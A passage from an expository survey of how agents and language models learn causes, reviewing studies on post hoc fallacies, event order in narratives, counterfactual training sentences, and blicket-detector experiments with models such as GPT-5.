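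The theorem also doesn't explain where the agent's knowledge comes from. Richens and Everitt stress that no amount of reward will produce it if the training data don't determine what causes what. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observation alone almost never determines this, so an agent that has only watched events follow one another can't in general become robust in this sense without further assumptions. The knowledge is also about interventions in general, not particular past events, so we couldn't learn from the sailor's decisions whether Tuesday's storm would have come even if the pressure had stayed up.

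Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions change their environment, as most do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents that pursue goals requiring many steps. How the world responds to such an agent's actions can be estimated from its choices, and the estimates improve as the goals get longer. An agent that optimizes only its next step needn't have learned this. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires agents to do well only on average, but its result doesn't in general reveal how simultaneous events affect each other.

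### Learning to experiment from recordings

The driver that copied an expert learned the wrong causes from its recordings. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that an imitator can still learn how to find causes, as long as the recordings show someone experimenting.

Lampinen and colleagues showed their agent recordings of an expert dealing with systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what else changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the action that would best achieve it. In the recordings, D never affected E, directly or indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act by itself in systems where D was the strongest influence on E.

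The agent ran the experiments, found the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched those of several simpler rules. One of these rules repeated whichever action had changed the goal variable most, which resembles the shortcut people used in Lagnado and Sloman's experiments, and two others relied on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had never seen those five together before.

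This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The recordings were of interventions, and they showed which changes the expert had made. The agent learned a procedure from them, but it learned the causes in each new system from its own experiments. A follow-up test showed that watching a new system without intervening wasn't enough.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict the next word. After it was given a few written examples of experiments, with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the same strategy to new cases.

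## Language models trained on temporal and counterfactual statements

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, so most of its evidence about causes comes from written descriptions of events. For example, a text might report that a barometer fell before a storm, or that the storm would have come even if the barometer hadn't fallen. Texts also state many causal facts outright, such as "smoking causes cancer", and a model that answers correctly about smoking may just be repeating one of these statements.

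Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, avoided this problem by inventing 100 events, named event1 to event100. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, by continuing the models' training on sentences about these events. Then they tested whether the models had inferred which events caused which.

### A hundred invented events

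The researchers drew up a causal graph of events and a timeline in which every cause came before its effects. A program then used these to generate 40,000 short passages for each training set. One set contained only temporal sentences, such as "event67 occurred prior to event71". Another contained only statements about whether events happened in the same place, and a third contained only counterfactuals. None of the passages stated that one event caused another.

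Joshi and colleagues tested a model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "event3 can cause event", and measuring the probability it assigned to "7" as the next number. They did the same for "event7 can cause event3" and for sentences denying any causal link, and averaged over several wordings. They took the most probable of the three claims as the model's answer.

### The order of the names

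In the first experiment, the temporal sentences used to train each model always mentioned the two events in the same order. One model was trained only on sentences like "X preceded Y", and another only on sentences like "Y followed X". Both sentences state the same fact, so a model that had learned it should do equally well in every cell of this table, which shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model chose X as the cause.

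| Training sentences | Test wording "X causes Y" | Test wording "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The models had learned which name comes first in a sentence. After training on many sentences in which event7 follows event3, a model predicts "event7" after almost anything that starts with "event3". When tested on "is caused by", the first model favored the false statement "X is caused by Y", which has the names in the familiar order, over the true "Y is caused by X". Phrases with no causal meaning, such as "X is related to Y", gave nearly the same figures.

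Versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters made the same mistake. But when as few as a tenth of the training sentences used the opposite order, the models relied on order much less. The habit has some basis in ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues looked up well-known causal relations in a large collection of text and found that the cause came first in 61% of the places where cause and effect appeared close together.

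### What the models inferred from "before"

The researchers then mixed the order of the names and tested the 7-billion-parameter model again.

| Training sentences | Expected inference | Model's accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 76.85% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 28.70% | 33.3% |
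| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The first row suggests that the model had learned temporal priority. But it also tended to commit the post hoc fallacy, inferring from temporal order that X caused Y. When it had to choose between "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", it chose the first for 71.29% of pairs. All three sizes of Llama 2 committed the fallacy more often than chance, and the rate rose with model size.

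Both results may arise because the model simply treats the earlier event as the cause. If X came first, such a model would reject the claim that Y caused X and accept the claim that X caused Y. The 76.85% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model understood why effects can't come before their causes. Similarly, a child can pick the first ball as the cause without knowing the general principle.

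Oddly, X really did cause Y in every pair used to test for the fallacy, so the model's answer was right even though "X happened before Y" doesn't justify it. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 108, which suggests that the graph had 108 direct causal links. The 100 events form 4,950 possible pairs, so an earlier event was seldom a direct cause of a later one.

Testing pairs in which X came before Y without causing it would have been more informative. If the model had called X the cause just as often in those pairs, it would have been relying on order alone. Joshi and colleagues don't report this for the model trained on temporal sentences. The training text also contained another clue to causation, because the program built each passage around a few causal chains, which made causally linked events more likely to appear in the same passage. Some of the model's apparently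 fallacious answers may have been reasonable inferences from that clue.

### What the models inferred from counterfactuals

The sentence "If X had not occurred, Y would not have occurred" nearly states that X caused Y, since on Lewis's theory this kind of dependence makes X a cause of Y. Yet the model inferred causation for only 31 of 108 pairs (28.70%), where guessing would get about 36. The shortfall is small enough to be chance, so the model probably learned nothing useful from these sentences, and we don't need to assume that it learned the opposite. Larger models did better than guessing on sentences in which Y would still have happened, but not on those in which it wouldn't have.

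The wording of the counterfactual sentences may have contributed. Each was a question and answer about whether one event would still happen without another, with an added assumption about other causes, as in "if event33 did not occur, and event84 has no other causes". The answer "no" meant that event33 was a cause of event84, and "yes" meant that it wasn't, so only the last word distinguished the two cases. The "yes" version is also strange, because it describes an event that happens without its only possible cause.

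Joshi and colleagues also trained a model on all three kinds of sentence together. It correctly identified the cause for 63.88% of the linked pairs. That result can't be attributed to the counterfactuals, because training on the temporal sentences alone pushed the model towards the same answer. On pairs with no causal link, it was right only 47.5% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the model trained only on sentences about places.

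None of this tests whether a model can learn causes from counterfactual contrast in the way that a rat or a child might. The counterfactual sentences were testimony about the result of a comparison that the model had no chance to make itself. The temporal sentences were also testimony, since they described the order of two events and didn't present one event repeatedly following another.

The model also had to recall these facts from training, because the test prompts didn't repeat them. This is like reading medical journals and answering questions about them later. A model that can't recall the facts might still reason correctly about the same sentences when they are in the prompt.

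### Teaching the models not to infer a cause

To correct the fallacy, Joshi and colleagues added explicit sentences to the training text, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8". They paired some of these with a statement that the first event came before the second. They left out the explicit sentences for some causal pairs and tested the model on those pairs. The model now output "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y".

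This shows that examples of order without causation can weaken the fallacy. But the held-out pairs were causal as well, so the corrected model was wrong more often than before. The test didn't offer "can't tell" as an option, which is the right answer for someone who knows only the order.

### Stories told backwards

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, studied how the order in which a text mentions events affects models' causal judgments when the facts are in the prompt. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 short stories about chains of events and asked whether one event in the story caused another. In one story, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser, but the story mentioned the fundraiser first and the exhibition last.

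GPT-4o did very well when the story followed the causal order. It did worse on stories told in reverse, especially long ones, because it often took the event mentioned first as the cause. The stories stated the causal links with words like "because of", which the model only had to follow, so this error isn't quite the post hoc fallacy. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help much, but asking it to list all the causal links in the story first did. When the researchers read the answers directly off that list, accuracy was as high for reversed stories as for forward ones. The improvement disappeared when they gave the model both the list and the story.

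*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that putting the effect before the cause made some models of that period significantly less accurate, especially when the text only implied the causal link.

Newer models still have trouble when a text tells events out of chronological order. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 passages and asked five models how every pair of events in each passage was related in time. The models were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen3.7-Flash and Mistral-Nemo, none of which is its developer's strongest. Many answers were unusable because the models lost count of the columns in a large table. Of DeepSeek's usable answers, 75% were right, but always answering "before" would have been right for 59% of the same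 pairs. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 73% and 62%.

The models failed most on flashbacks, where both the story and the list of events put the later event first. Sakhawat and colleagues didn't ask about causes, but a model that mistakes the order of two events can't use temporal priority to rule out the wrong cause.

Verb forms also carry information about time. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and six open models a story in which Rob is doing the dishes, Alisha arranges flowers in a vase, and some sentences later there is a loud noise. If Rob "was washing" the dishes, he may still have been doing so when the noise came, so he could have caused it. If he "washed" them, the vase is the more likely cause. Human readers use this cue, but many of the models struggled with it, partly because they often misread the verb.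 For example, "Lena was running downstairs" doesn't imply that she got there. People judged statements like "Lena not downstairs" to be true in 71% of such cases, and the models in 18%.

### Medicines that make no difference

In most of these studies, the text tells the model how events are related. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) instead gave models the raw cases in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* Each of 1,000 lists recorded whether each of 20 to 100 patients had taken a medicine and whether they had recovered. Recovery was equally common with and without the medicine, so ΔP was zero. The models rated the medicine's effectiveness from 0 (doesn't work) to 100 (works perfectly).

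GPT-4o mini's average rating was 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 33. Gemini answered zero in about a fifth of cases, Claude in 4.6% and GPT-4o mini in none. A list contains everything needed to compute ΔP, so these models either didn't compute it or didn't base their answers on it alone.

The ratings may exaggerate the error, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, because models may avoid the ends of a scale. People also rate such medicines well above zero, as in the experiments by Shankar and colleagues, though the two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable.

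### Before-and-after figures in newer models

A more recent study, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), comes closer to everyday post hoc reasoning. The study tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on six business scenarios. In one, managers made decisions faster after their firm adopted AI, but there was no comparison group. The evidence in the other five was also too weak to establish a cause.

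Each model received the same figures with two kinds of request, one to examine them academically "from the perspective of causal relationships" and the other for advice that the user could present at a management meeting. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

| Model | Cautious answers, academic request | Cautious answers, request for advice | Cautious after a reminder |
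|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| GPT 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

The last column comes from a second run, in which Okumura followed each piece of advice with a one-sentence request to reconsider it in terms of causal relationships. For the scenario about faster decisions, none of the 40 pieces of advice was cautious. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five, the user had more or less decided to act and wanted help proposing or explaining the action.

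These models could clearly identify the weakness of a before-and-after comparison. But the academic request and the reminder both mentioned causal relationships, which indicated what to look for. Leaving a warning out of a management presentation also doesn't prove that a model mistook the correlation for causation, though the result is much the same for a manager who acts on the advice. Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own. Okumura graded 50 of them before seeing Claude's grades and agreed with 90% of those grades.

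### Supposing that an event had not happened

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Document Layout to Causal Topology*, tested GPT-5.4 and three other models on questions about timelines, some of which began with a premise such as "if an event had not occurred". GPT-5.4 answered 51.3% correctly by itself. Its score rose to 70.4% when the researchers broke the task into three steps:

1. The model lists the events with their dates and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. Events that merely follow one another get no arrow.
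2. If the question supposes that an event didn't happen, a program deletes that event or the arrows leading out of it.
3. The model answers from the original text and the altered graph together, and checks the one against the other.

In the second step, a program uses a graph to carry out the imagined intervention described by counterfactual theories. Leaving this step out lowered the score by only 2.9 points, to 67.5%, while skipping the step that turns the model's notes into a proper graph lowered it to 63.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from other parts of the procedure, although the loss on the counterfactual questions alone could have been much larger. The test also included questions about unstated time limits, long delays and several people at once, so 51.3% doesn't measure counterfactual reasoning alone.

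### Causal parrots

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 outperformed existing methods on a range of causal reasoning tests. Matej Zečević and colleagues argued the same year that such models are "causal parrots", which do well by repeating causal facts they have read. Joshi and colleagues' results fit that view, since Llama 2 inferred little about events for which it had read no causal statements.

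Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) defend a similar position in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They think that language models only retrieve causal knowledge and don't work out anything new. The theoretical part of their argument is that a model predicts each word from the words before it, and the order of words is not the order of causes. That is true, but it doesn't show that models can only retrieve. To predict the next word in a report of an experiment, a model may have to work out what the experiment showed, and writing one word at a time doesn't limit how it does so.

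They also wrote questions from news articles published after Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus were trained. All four models did worse on these than on older sets of questions. On the harder version, Claude 3 Opus scored below 70%, and the smallest Llama 2 got about half right. But this version also included misleading false causes, which made the questions harder, so missing knowledge can't explain the whole drop.

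*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that models scored about half as high on texts that named the causal events least explicitly as on those that named them most explicitly. The models had trouble even with the most explicit texts.

Stories that contradict common knowledge are a better test, because the text contains all the information needed to answer. Yamin and colleagues built stories from a large database of causal claims and compared ordinary causal links with links that the model itself rated as unusual.

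| Stories | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer read off a list of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, ordinary links | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written, unusual links | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Real sentences, ordinary links | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Real sentences, unusual links | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The table supports both sides of the dispute. The first column supports the parrot view, since the models often answered from their training rather than from the story. In the last column, the same models extracted the unusual links correctly, so they weren't limited to repeating familiar ones. However, extracting a link that a story states is mostly reading, rather than discovering a new cause.

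The best evidence of discovery comes from models that run their own experiments. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used a version of the blicket detector with an invented name, the "nexiom machine". Two of four objects are nexioms, and the machine switches on either when at least one nexiom is on it or only when both are. The player isn't told how many nexioms there are, and can try any combination of objects before having to identify the nexioms and the rule. The table shows how many players got both completely right.

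| Player | Machine needs both nexioms | Either nexiom is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 could not have read anywhere which two objects were nexioms. With 32 possible combinations of objects and rule, luck is a poor explanation for its 46 successes in 48 games. GPT-5 must have inferred the answer from the contrast between tests that switched the machine on and tests that didn't. The claim that language models can only repeat causal statements is therefore false, at least for GPT-5. GPT-5 may well have learned how to investigate blicket detectors by reading about them, but people also learn methods from books, and using a method to find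 an unknown cause is still inference.

This ability is fairly recent. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model from 2022, couldn't work out from observations how a blicket detector worked. The weaker models in the table had the most trouble when the machine needed both nexioms, the objects that switch it on. If A alone switches the machine on, A is certainly a nexiom, but if A and B switch it on together, the cause could be A, B or the pair, and further tests are needed to find out which.

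The nexiom machine is still easy to experiment on. It never fails, nothing hidden affects it, and four objects allow only 15 combinations. GPT-5 ran about ten tests on average in the games it won where both nexioms were necessary, and successful adults ran about eleven. Each result can at best halve the list of explanations, so a perfect player would need about five tests. Trying most of the combinations works with four objects, but ten objects would allow 1,023.

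*CausaLab* (2026) sets a harder task, in which an agent studies old records of a simulated system and can then intervene a limited number of times. To succeed, it must both predict how a second system will behave and correctly describe the hidden causal links. Newer models also do better at analysing data. In one set of results from *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data-science agents, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1%, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5.
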